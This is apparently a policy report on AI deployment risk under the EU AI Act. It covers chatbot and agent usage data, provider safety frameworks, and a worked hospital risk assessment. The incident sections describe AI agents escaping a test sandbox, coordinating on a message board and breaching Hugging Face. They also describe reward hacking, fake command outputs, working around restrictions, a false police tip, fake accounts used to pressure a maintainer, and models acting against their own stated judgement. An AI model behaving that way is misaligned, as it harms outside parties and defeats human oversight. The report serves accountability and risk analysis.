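The largest public study of chatbot use, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), came from OpenAI and academic economists. By July 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent roughly 2.5 billion messages a day. Software sorted a large sample of messages by topic, so no person had to read them. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, and only about 4% were about programming.

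At that scale, a fault that affects one user in 100,000 each week affects 7,000 people. But the stakes are hard to judge from the topic, since "practical guidance" can mean help with a recipe or with chest pain. The study also covered only consumer accounts, so it left out business accounts and the products that downstream providers build on OpenAI's models, the uses a model provider knows least about.

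### How long agents act without human input

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studies agents rather than chatbots, using data from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and from individual actions that other firms' agents took using Anthropic's models. In Claude Code, a typical stretch of work between human inputs lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was fairly smooth across model releases, so part of it probably comes from users trusting the agent with more work.

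Experienced users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving every action to watching for problems. A provider could conclude that oversight had collapsed or improved, depending on whether it counted only approvals or only interruptions.

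Nearly half of the actions by other firms' agents involved software engineering. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a billion actions would include eight million irreversible ones. Claude classified the actions from the text of each request, which didn't show whether a person was actually checking the result. Anthropic saw these actions one at a time, so it couldn't measure how long other firms' agents ran. The data come from one company and end before the incidents of summer 2026.

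To learn more about a particular agent, outsiders depend on what its developer publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agents. The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and nothing about third-party testing for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy. A developer may run tests without publishing them, so the index measures disclosure, not safety. It also doesn't record how many people use each agent or how often one causes harm.

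### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This probably weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

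The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and released the update. Both the training signal and the trial relied on what users liked, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting flattery.

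Researchers already knew that models tend to please their users, so the case mainly involves a known inadequacy. The deployment context made the problem large, because about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and many asked it for personal advice. A single update changed the model's behaviour for all of its users at once, which is the correlated failure that the variance formula describes. Central control also made the update easy to withdraw. Limited explainability played a smaller part, as OpenAI could offer only a preliminary account of which training changes had combined to cause the problem, and interaction with other models played no known part.

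The extent of the harm is still unclear. OpenAI knew how many people used ChatGPT but published no estimate of how many had acted on bad advice, and the public examples were mostly screenshots that people had chosen to share.

### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face began with ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had no permission to use the internet or contact each other. They exploited previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service to do both, then broke into Hugging Face and accessed a few other outside services.

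*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises findings by METR and Redwood Research, which counted about 1,200 agents on an improvised message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the models the company hosts for the public.

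OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. The table combines OpenAI's timeline with details from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
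| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to agents on the message board and let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security investigation; repairs later erase the message board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
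| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 20 July | After an alert the day before, OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full capability, so it ran them without the safeguards it uses in its products, and its monitor of written reasoning didn't cover these runs. Some agents could also reason for far longer than customers' agents can. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

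OpenAI later measured how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and reported that this tendency "can drop" more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and standing instructions. This is strong evidence that deployment context matters, because the comparison appears to change only the setting. But OpenAI produced the result itself, and "can drop" suggests a best case. If the original rate was high, even a hundredth of it could still matter in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

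Many separate failures became a joint one because the agents interacted. One agent hesitated because its target was outside the assigned task, then continued when another posted a go-ahead on a shared board with a six-minute deadline. Others read the same board and refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Vaid's experiments had shown a similar mixture of copying and refusal. OpenAI believes the agents' habit of seeking each other out began in training that rewarded teamwork and carried over to tasks where they should have worked alone.

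Two known flaws, reward hacking and a reluctance to give up on impossible tasks, motivated the agents' attack. Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden answers by cheating, but they mistakenly believed the scoring system would check how they got them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Limited explainability probably contributed least to the breach itself, since the agents often wrote their plans openly in reasoning that nobody was reading. The falsified records described earlier were less serious than they might sound. Greenblatt calls the fake command outputs tests that were easy to notice, and the investigators saw no successful edits to the original transcripts.

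The accounts differ mainly on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. When it first disclosed its role, OpenAI (2026) described models "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents had found a general way to produce answers within four hours, and attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's August account includes both motives. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would not have deterred agents that already had them.

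METR and Redwood studied almost nothing outside 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the quality of OpenAI's response. They took no payment. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents, so outsiders can't judge how far the wording encouraged the agents' behaviour.

### Anthropic's reports from July to October 2026

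At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. A wider search later found a fourth case. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models had not escaped. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, they had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. SecurityWeek reports that in the case that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside parties installed, and used it to enter a security company's systems.

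In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described a broader set of cases, involving unintended actions on real websites, including some that US government agencies run. In most of these cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, for instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

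The deployment context contributed mainly by providing live internet access in settings where the company didn't expect real consequences. The known inadequacy was the model's persistence, as in the Hugging Face breach. Each of the four cybersecurity cases involved a single copy of Claude, so interaction between AI systems played no part. Limited explainability makes the cause harder to determine, because a model that mentions a simulation in its reasoning may not be acting on that belief. Anthropic tested this by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation.

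Anthropic called the impact of the October cases minimal, and the police system had marked the false tip as spam. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", *The Business Times* reported in October. The larger question is how much of this applies to customers. In its assessment of the cybersecurity cases, Anthropic judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to attack anything. That is reasonable for break-ins, but the October report also covers the company's internal use of Claude, so milder ways of getting around a restriction also occur outside staged attacks.

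### The UK AI Security Institute's test and its replays

In another July test, which AISI ran, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported no resulting harm. It had deliberately left internet access on and cyber safeguards off, so the model did not gain access by escaping or through a configuration error.

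AISI then replayed the scenario with parts of it changed, so this case reveals more about causes than the other 2026 cases. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. When researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. A provider that tested the model's values by asking questions would therefore often have got reassuring answers that didn't predict its actions.

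Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they more often stated that they were in a test, so the lower rate may not carry over to real use. AISI chose this scenario because it had already gone wrong, so attacks will be more common in the replays than in a random sample of tests.

The deployment context gave the model the opportunity, and its main inadequacy was the gap between its stated judgement and its conduct. Interaction between AI models contributed little, because the model was dealing with a person. The improvement in newer models remains uncertain because explainability is limited. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", so the two organisations agree that it was bad. It is still unknown how a publicly available model would behave on an ordinary task with safeguards on.

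### The European Commission's questions

According to a news report on Euronext, Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them privately before the incidents became public. OpenAI also filed a serious incident report, though *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether the Act required it.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged the documents that companies had volunteered insufficient and sent the companies formal requests. One topic of the requests was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. According to the European Commission, the independent experts on its Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about losses of control and how well people can monitor models.

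By late November, the Commission had asked the two companies for more information. Uuk cites a Rapporteur article in which a spokesperson said the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, a question that directly concerns explainability. Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves published evidence of this trend, which suggests that the monitor OpenAI wishes it had been running in July may work less well on future models.

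The latest news on enforcement is from early December, when people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Proceedings would not be a finding of guilt. Under the rules in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, companies can respond in writing to preliminary findings and access the file before any fine.

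### Whether the Act covers models under test

All of these 2026 cases happened during testing or internal use, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies that early. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025) had already listed duties during development as one of the law's uncertain points.

The case against coverage rests on the text. A recital that the Future of Life Institute reproduces excludes "research, testing and development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. It separately excludes models that exist only for scientific research. The European Commission's public guidance describes the exemption the same way. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes from a test as one that a company has put into service. OpenAI never meant to release the research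 model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so this argument fits that model well.

The Commission accepts part of the argument. An official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). But the official said the Act becomes enforceable when a model escapes and affects the EU market, and the Hugging Face breach affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

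That comparison explains why a regulator would want the power, but it is weaker evidence that the regulator has it. The Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the market, which is different from affecting a market. If a prototype car rolls off a test track and injures someone, the manufacturer may well be liable, but it hasn't put the car on sale. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but it defines such testing as a trial that gathers data on a system's intended purpose, which doesn't obviously describe an accident.

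Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is stronger for companies that already sell advanced models. Article 55 requires them to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, and that requirement would have little effect if it never covered anything before release. The Commission would still have to connect the failure to a model on the market. OpenAI's released model GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, but METR and Redwood attribute only about 5% of the activity to it.

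The Commission could also argue that a company puts a model into service when its own staff start using it for everyday work. This argument might cover some of the internal use described in Anthropic's October report, but it would not obviously cover a model being tested. The Act's definition also refers to a provider's own use in the EU, and both companies have their headquarters in the United States.

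The critics' reading is therefore better for a model that never leaves research, but the Commission has a reasonable case where a released model was involved. On the critics' reading, companies could run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards at a stage the Act doesn't cover. That is a good reason to amend the Act, but it doesn't change what the current text means.

### Why the incidents don't yield a rate

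The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on four things:

reported incidents = uses × chance of an incident × share noticed × share reported

Suppose AI models are used a million times, and each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident. If companies notice half of the expected 100 incidents and report a fifth of the ones they notice, the public hears of 10. If companies start reporting everything they notice, that number rises to 50, even though the models are no more dangerous.

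The share of incidents that get reported is uncertain because companies decide what to disclose and the legal threshold for reporting is vague. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on the later "RubyGems" incident, although it was in contact with the AI Office about it. Bot Mutiny reports that experts on the Scientific Panel worried that many incidents go unreported. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants the companies to log such cases systematically.

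Companies also differ in how thoroughly they search for incidents, so an incident count can make the more careful company look worse. Anthropic found its fourth cybersecurity case by searching far more transcripts, and a competitor that never searched would have had fewer incidents on record.

Public databases don't solve this problem. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, is dated 20 July, a day before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The entry's AI-generated explanation attributes the breach to "malfunction or misuse", which are very different causes, and anyone counting entries would need to know which one applied.

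Anthropic's search found four cases in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. Such a denominator is rare, but most of those transcripts presumably had nothing to do with attacking a computer system, so the rate greatly understates the risk in the setting where the failures occurred. A more useful denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had instructions to attack and a live connection. The count of four is also ambiguous, because one case involved Claude Opus 4.7 attacking the same company's website in four separate runs, which could be counted as one case or four.

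Anthropic's autonomy study covers customers with ordinary safeguards, while the worst incidents of 2026 came from tests with safeguards off. The usage data therefore can't show how often such incidents occur, because dividing them by the number of customer sessions would give a rate that applied to neither group.

Usage data and incident reports cannot rule out harms that nobody has seen yet. Like test results, they may not include rare failures. A failure with a 1 in 100 million chance per session would probably not appear in a million sessions, but a service with a billion monthly sessions would average ten such failures a month.

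## What providers' published risk documents cover

AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and system cards, which report test results. Companies give the AI Office a fuller account in the Model Report. The published documents are good evidence of what a company plans to look for, but weaker evidence of what it does.

### METR's model framework

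METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates what full coverage might look like. METR wrote it as an imaginary AI developer's framework, drew mainly on the Code, and put the text in the public domain. In the August 2025 version, the developer always assesses the Code's four compulsory risks and chooses any further risks partly by considering the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. The framework's lists of these condense the Code's but still include all four sources, with explainability appearing as "inappropriate model transparency".

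Under the version METR published in November 2025, the developer also tests a model again when its setting changes. The developer runs lighter tests before giving the model new tools, opening it to new teams or using it for significant internal operations. It runs a full assessment after any material change in the model's capabilities, propensities, configurations or affordances. A developer that connected an old model to a payment system would probably have to reassess it, even though the model was the same.

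The risk tiers, levels of danger that call for particular precautions, still depend on capabilities. For example, a model reaches the cyberattack tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, regardless of how many people use it. The deployment setting can trigger a new assessment, but it can't move a model into a higher tier by itself.

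METR does not offer the framework as a safety standard. In the November version, METR says it does not believe the framework is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### OpenAI's framework under the Code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the framework the company uses to follow the Code. It also serves as OpenAI's framework under a California law. The table shows where the four sources come up.

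| Source | Identifying risks | Testing and analysis | Deciding on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Only in general terms, such as "use, or deployment" | The highest cyber and biological tiers consider tools; OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound because scaffolds improve | Safeguards depend partly on the release strategy |
| Limits of explainability | Not named | Loss-of-control tiers consider whether a model can evade monitoring of its written reasoning | Only through those tiers |
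| Interactions with other AI models | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Known inadequacies, such as hallucination and bias | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Most of the gaps arise at the first step, when providers identify risks. OpenAI identifies risks by considering whether "frontier capabilities create a risk of severe harm", and its framework currently covers only the four risks that the Code makes compulsory. Hallucination and discrimination mostly lead to other kinds of harm, so the framework excludes them before testing begins.

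The framework's definition of systemic risk may also direct attention towards sudden disasters and away from small losses that add up. OpenAI's example of severe harm, which is only part of the definition, is a model that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". If bad advice from a model cost 20 million people $60 each, the total would be $1.2 billion, but the losses wouldn't arise from a single incident.

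OpenAI's rule for updates leaves another gap. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the Model Reports on its most capable models, and it considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. METR's version of this exception also requires that the model's propensities and affordances have not changed. If a model's user base tripled while its capabilities stayed the same, OpenAI could use the exception, but METR's hypothetical developer could not.

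OpenAI partly closes this gap with a separate rule that it will update a report if the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems" materially increase risk. But someone must first notice the increase, and the rule covers integration into a customer's systems only if "use" is read broadly.

### Test results and comparisons between companies

OpenAI's framework does not describe all of the company's testing, which also measures hallucination rates. Anthropic tests for hallucination and bias, and both Anthropic and Google have published evidence of what a model's written reasoning leaves out.

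These companies therefore test for known inadequacies and limits of explainability. It is harder to tell how much the results affect the decision to release a model. Readers can't tell from a published hallucination rate of 4.2% whether a rate of 12% would have delayed the release, or whether any rate would have.

In *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, an early systematic comparison, Stelling and colleagues (2025) searched public documents from more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety and security measure in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found such passages from at least five companies. They were looking for precedents and did not judge compliance. This is good evidence that the drafters were asking for things the industry already knew about, but one relevant sentence in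 a policy doesn't show that a company carries out the whole measure.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares what companies promise. Two elements the policies share concern what a model can do rather than how many people rely on it: plans to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready, and plans to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate their full capabilities.

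In the most recent comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers graded companies in six areas. Anthropic had the highest overall grade and led in five areas, partly because it was relatively transparent. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with varied outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades, with Mistral last.

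Mistral and xAI have both signed the Safety and Security chapter, so signing doesn't reliably predict how a company scores. Grades that reward transparency don't fully distinguish a company that tests little from one that publishes little. They also cover broad areas, so a good grade in risk assessment doesn't mean a company has considered, for example, how its model behaves alongside a competitor's.

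### What OpenAI has published since July 2026

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could start enforcing the rules, OpenAI described its approach to EU law in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). The company pointed to its testing before release, its system cards, its work with outside experts and its two safety frameworks. Its main example was cybersecurity, where the same skills help attackers and defenders, so OpenAI addresses deployment context by running a trusted-access programme for legitimate defenders. The account is otherwise general. It does not go through the Code's measures one by one or mention the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had disclosed ten days earlier.

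By then the framework was already going out of date. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

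OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers a model from training to release. OpenAI divides this process into three stages and reviews the safety of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). In the table, alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend, and classifiers are software that detects dangerous requests or actions.

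| Stage | Setting | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated from the internet | Containment and monitoring |
| Staff use | Access to the internet, internal chat, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Many more users, tasks and environments | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Deployment context is much more prominent here than in the earlier framework. OpenAI describes the move to staff use as a major change in risk, even though the model may be the same. Explainability also has a role, because the company tests how easily people can monitor a model during training and before release. OpenAI at least recognises the scale at which agents can interact. One reason it gives for strict controls on research is that researchers sometimes use larger groups of agents than customers do, such as the 10,000 it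 combined to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

OpenAI accepts that it can't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, but it relies on alignment more after release. This is open to question because a released model could affect far more people. The greater reliance is partly justified, since a released model has had safety training and reviews that a research model may lack, but any fault those reviews miss will be present in many products.

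On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training task found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took 2.5 hours to stop the run. OpenAI now describes a central system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. The company also describes an automatic stop when monitoring detects internet access, which would remove much of the delay if it works as intended.

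### Whether capability thresholds neglect the setting

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of a model. If so, these frameworks could be criticized because companies set thresholds by capability and treat context as an afterthought. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for severe risks, fits this description fairly well. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI also wants the US Congress to adopt "capability-based" national safety rules.

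OpenAI took tools and access into account when it classified Astra's risk. According to *Path to Astra*, the company placed the model at the Critical level because, "with the right tools and access", it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The threshold is based on a setting that favours the attacker, which is sensible for cyberattacks because an attacker will look for such a setting.

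The same approach doesn't work for harms that depend on wide use or poor supervision, because a model can become more widely used or less well supervised without moving into a higher tier. The criticism is therefore strongest for known inadequacies and correlated failures, and weaker for the choice of safeguards, because OpenAI considers how it will release a model when choosing them.

Providers can reply that capability is what they can measure before release. OpenAI makes a related argument in its framework, suggesting that monitoring after deployment may deal with the risks of harmful manipulation better than tests beforehand. The providers' reply is convincing for many downstream uses, because nobody can test a product that doesn't exist yet. Capability tests also let a provider compare one model with the next under the same conditions.

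It is less convincing for a provider's own products, because the provider already knows their tools, instructions and approximate number of users. Before staff start using a new model, OpenAI replays records of work with Codex, its programming agent, to see how the model tends to behave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists "deployment simulation" among the company's methods. A provider that can simulate a product could also set a threshold for it, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised actions in replayed sessions. It could then limit the number of users until it has seen how the model behaves in practice.

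### What documents and embedded assessors can establish

A company may have acted on a risk that its public documents don't mention. OpenAI's framework, for instance, doesn't mention hallucination, but the company tests for it. The AI Office can also see information that the public can't, because it receives the Model Report.

A stated procedure doesn't prove that anyone followed it. OpenAI's framework lists the Head of Preparedness among those who can propose changes to it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. An outsider can't settle the disagreement by reading the framework.

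Outside assessors who work within a company may be able to check such things. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes work by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These organizations assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring, each within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

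Embedded assessors can compare a written procedure with what staff did, for example by checking how often they received an alert and let a run continue. Assessors may also see models that the company hasn't released, which is important because the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests. Standing access could give them more time than METR and Redwood had after the Hugging Face breach, and a chance to examine a model before the company withdraws it. Goodfire's experience with model internals may help it check claims about explainability.

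Working inside one company does not let assessors see how a hospital supervises the model it buys, or how that model interacts with a competitor's model. METR has access at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but confidentiality could prevent it from combining what it learns. Assessments are also limited to an agreed scope, so a favourable report on alignment gives no information about bias or the number of users if the scope leaves them out.

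Assessors also need staff who are willing to talk to them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, after the company dismissed them. They argue that fear and unclear rules are weakening accountability to outsiders. All three had worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang had helped lead the safety-case programme. Their letter gives one side of a dispute, and it doesn't show that the embedded assessors have lost any access. But documents alone may not explain why a team ignored a warning, and an employee who fears dismissal is less likely to volunteer the reason.

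## How a provider can assess these sources, step by step

Under the Code, a signatory first identifies the systemic risks its model could pose, then analyses each one, decides whether it is acceptable and reports the result to the AI Office. The signatory must finish this process before placing the model on the market, and repeat it when conditions change materially. The Code has no separate procedure for deployment context, limits of explainability, interactions or known inadequacies, so a provider has to look for each of them at every step.

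In a hypothetical case, a company provides a general-purpose model, and a downstream provider builds it into software that reads medical scans. Hospitals across the EU use the software for 50,000 relevant cases a month. A doctor reviews each reading, and a second company's model then checks the result.

### Identifying risks and writing scenarios

Under Measure 2.1, the provider first lists a broad range of risks that fit the types in the Act's definition, such as risks to public health. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. The four compulsory risks stay on the list whatever it decides. In the hospital case, the provider would list harm to patients from wrong readings. It would then ask how widely hospitals might use the software, whether anyone can find out why a reading is wrong, which other models the hospitals rely on, and where the model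 tends to fail.

The question about use should cover future as well as present use. In a recital, Samwald and colleagues call for providers to extrapolate current adoption rates when they identify systemic risks. If 20 hospitals use the software today and 10 more adopt it every month, the provider should assess the risk for the number of hospitals it expects to be using the software.

The provider makes this decision before it has much evidence, so it should start with a rough calculation of the impact and keep any risk it is unsure about on the list.

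Measure 2.2 then requires scenarios, which describe how a risk could turn into harm. The Code lets the provider decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, choose scenarios for cyberattacks by combining types of attacker, target and method. Their example produces 560 combinations, which they narrow down by removing implausible ones and favouring those with historical precedents. For accidents, a provider could combine users, tasks and workplaces in the same way.

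In one possible scenario for the hospitals, the model misreads scans from an older type of scanner. Doctors see its explanation before they look at the scan, and many accept it. The second model learned from similar data and often makes the same mistake. Engineers can't tell what the model is responding to, so hospitals go on using it for months. All four sources contribute to the harm, and a provider that wrote a separate scenario for each would miss how they combine.

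### Gathering information and testing the model

Measure 3.1 covers information that isn't tied to one model, such as market analyses, incident databases, expert interviews and consultations with the people affected. Measure 3.2 covers tests of the model itself. The table lists what the provider could look for in the hospital case.

| Source | Outside information | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | How many scans hospitals process and how they organise review | Doctors use the finished software on scans that include planted errors |
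| Limits of explainability | Research on whether explanations of scan readings are reliable | Engineers check whether the model's explanations help to predict its errors |
| Interactions with other AI models | Which other models the hospitals use | Both models read the same scans, so that testers can count shared errors |
| Known inadequacies | Incidents involving similar models | Testers measure error rates for each patient group and type of scanner |

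Appendix 3.2 sets two standards for how thoroughly testers should draw out a model's capabilities. They must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and they must match its expected conditions of use, including equivalent tools and scaffolds. The provider should base these conditions on the products it plans or is considering, and on products it knows people have built with similar models. The skill standard matters most for cyberattacks, and the conditions standard for the hospitals, where the danger comes from ordinary use by people who mean no harm.

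The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. That may be enough to run a benchmark, but recruiting doctors and testing them with realistic workloads could easily take longer. The provider also has to show that the results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, for example by describing how the test differs from real use. If the doctors in the test had ten minutes per scan and hospital doctors have three, the provider should mention this in the Model Report.

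A model's score also depends on how the provider combines its results. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, organised 19 public benchmarks by the Code's four compulsory risks and added simulated deployment contexts. The 18 models they tested scored 14 to 37 points lower when judged by their worst results instead of their average. An average is useful for comparing models, but a hospital with the older scanner needs the result for that scanner.

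Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. The AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and discussed its proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, evaluators should have expertise in the subject and be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. The Commission describes these as the AI Office's current views, which may change. In the hospital case, expertise in the subject should mean that some evaluators know how to read scans.

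### Choosing a modelling method

Measure 3.3 requires "state-of-the-art" risk modelling, but there is no agreement on what that is. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary of a memo written with researchers at Oxford, points out that neither the Act nor the Code explains what makes a practice state of the art or how to resolve competing claims. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, also reports no consensus. A provider therefore has to choose a method and record its reasons, and the AI Office can request that record.

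Two methods from older safety-critical industries suit the hospital case. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is used to find ways people and machines could lose control of a process. An event tree starts from one event, such as a wrong reading, and follows the possible outcomes with a probability at each branch. STPA is better for finding what could go wrong, and an event tree is better for estimating how often that would happen.

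### Finding hazards with STPA

STPA is based on a theory that accidents result from failures of control, not only from chains of broken parts. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains the method for software that uses machine learning. The analyst names the losses to prevent, the conditions that could lead to them (hazards), and the requirements that would prevent those conditions (constraints). The analyst then maps who controls what and what feedback they receive, and looks for control actions that would be unsafe to take or to omit.

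| STPA term | In the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Loss | A patient goes without treatment because of a wrong reading |
| Hazard | A wrong reading becomes the final result |
| Constraint | The hospital must correct wrong readings before anyone acts on them |
| Control structure | The provider updates the model, the software company configures it, the hospital sets review rules and the doctor approves readings; reports of errors travel back the other way |
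| Unsafe control action | The hospital suspends the software several weeks after errors begin |
| Loss scenario | Doctors notice odd readings from one scanner, but their reports wait in the software company's support queue |

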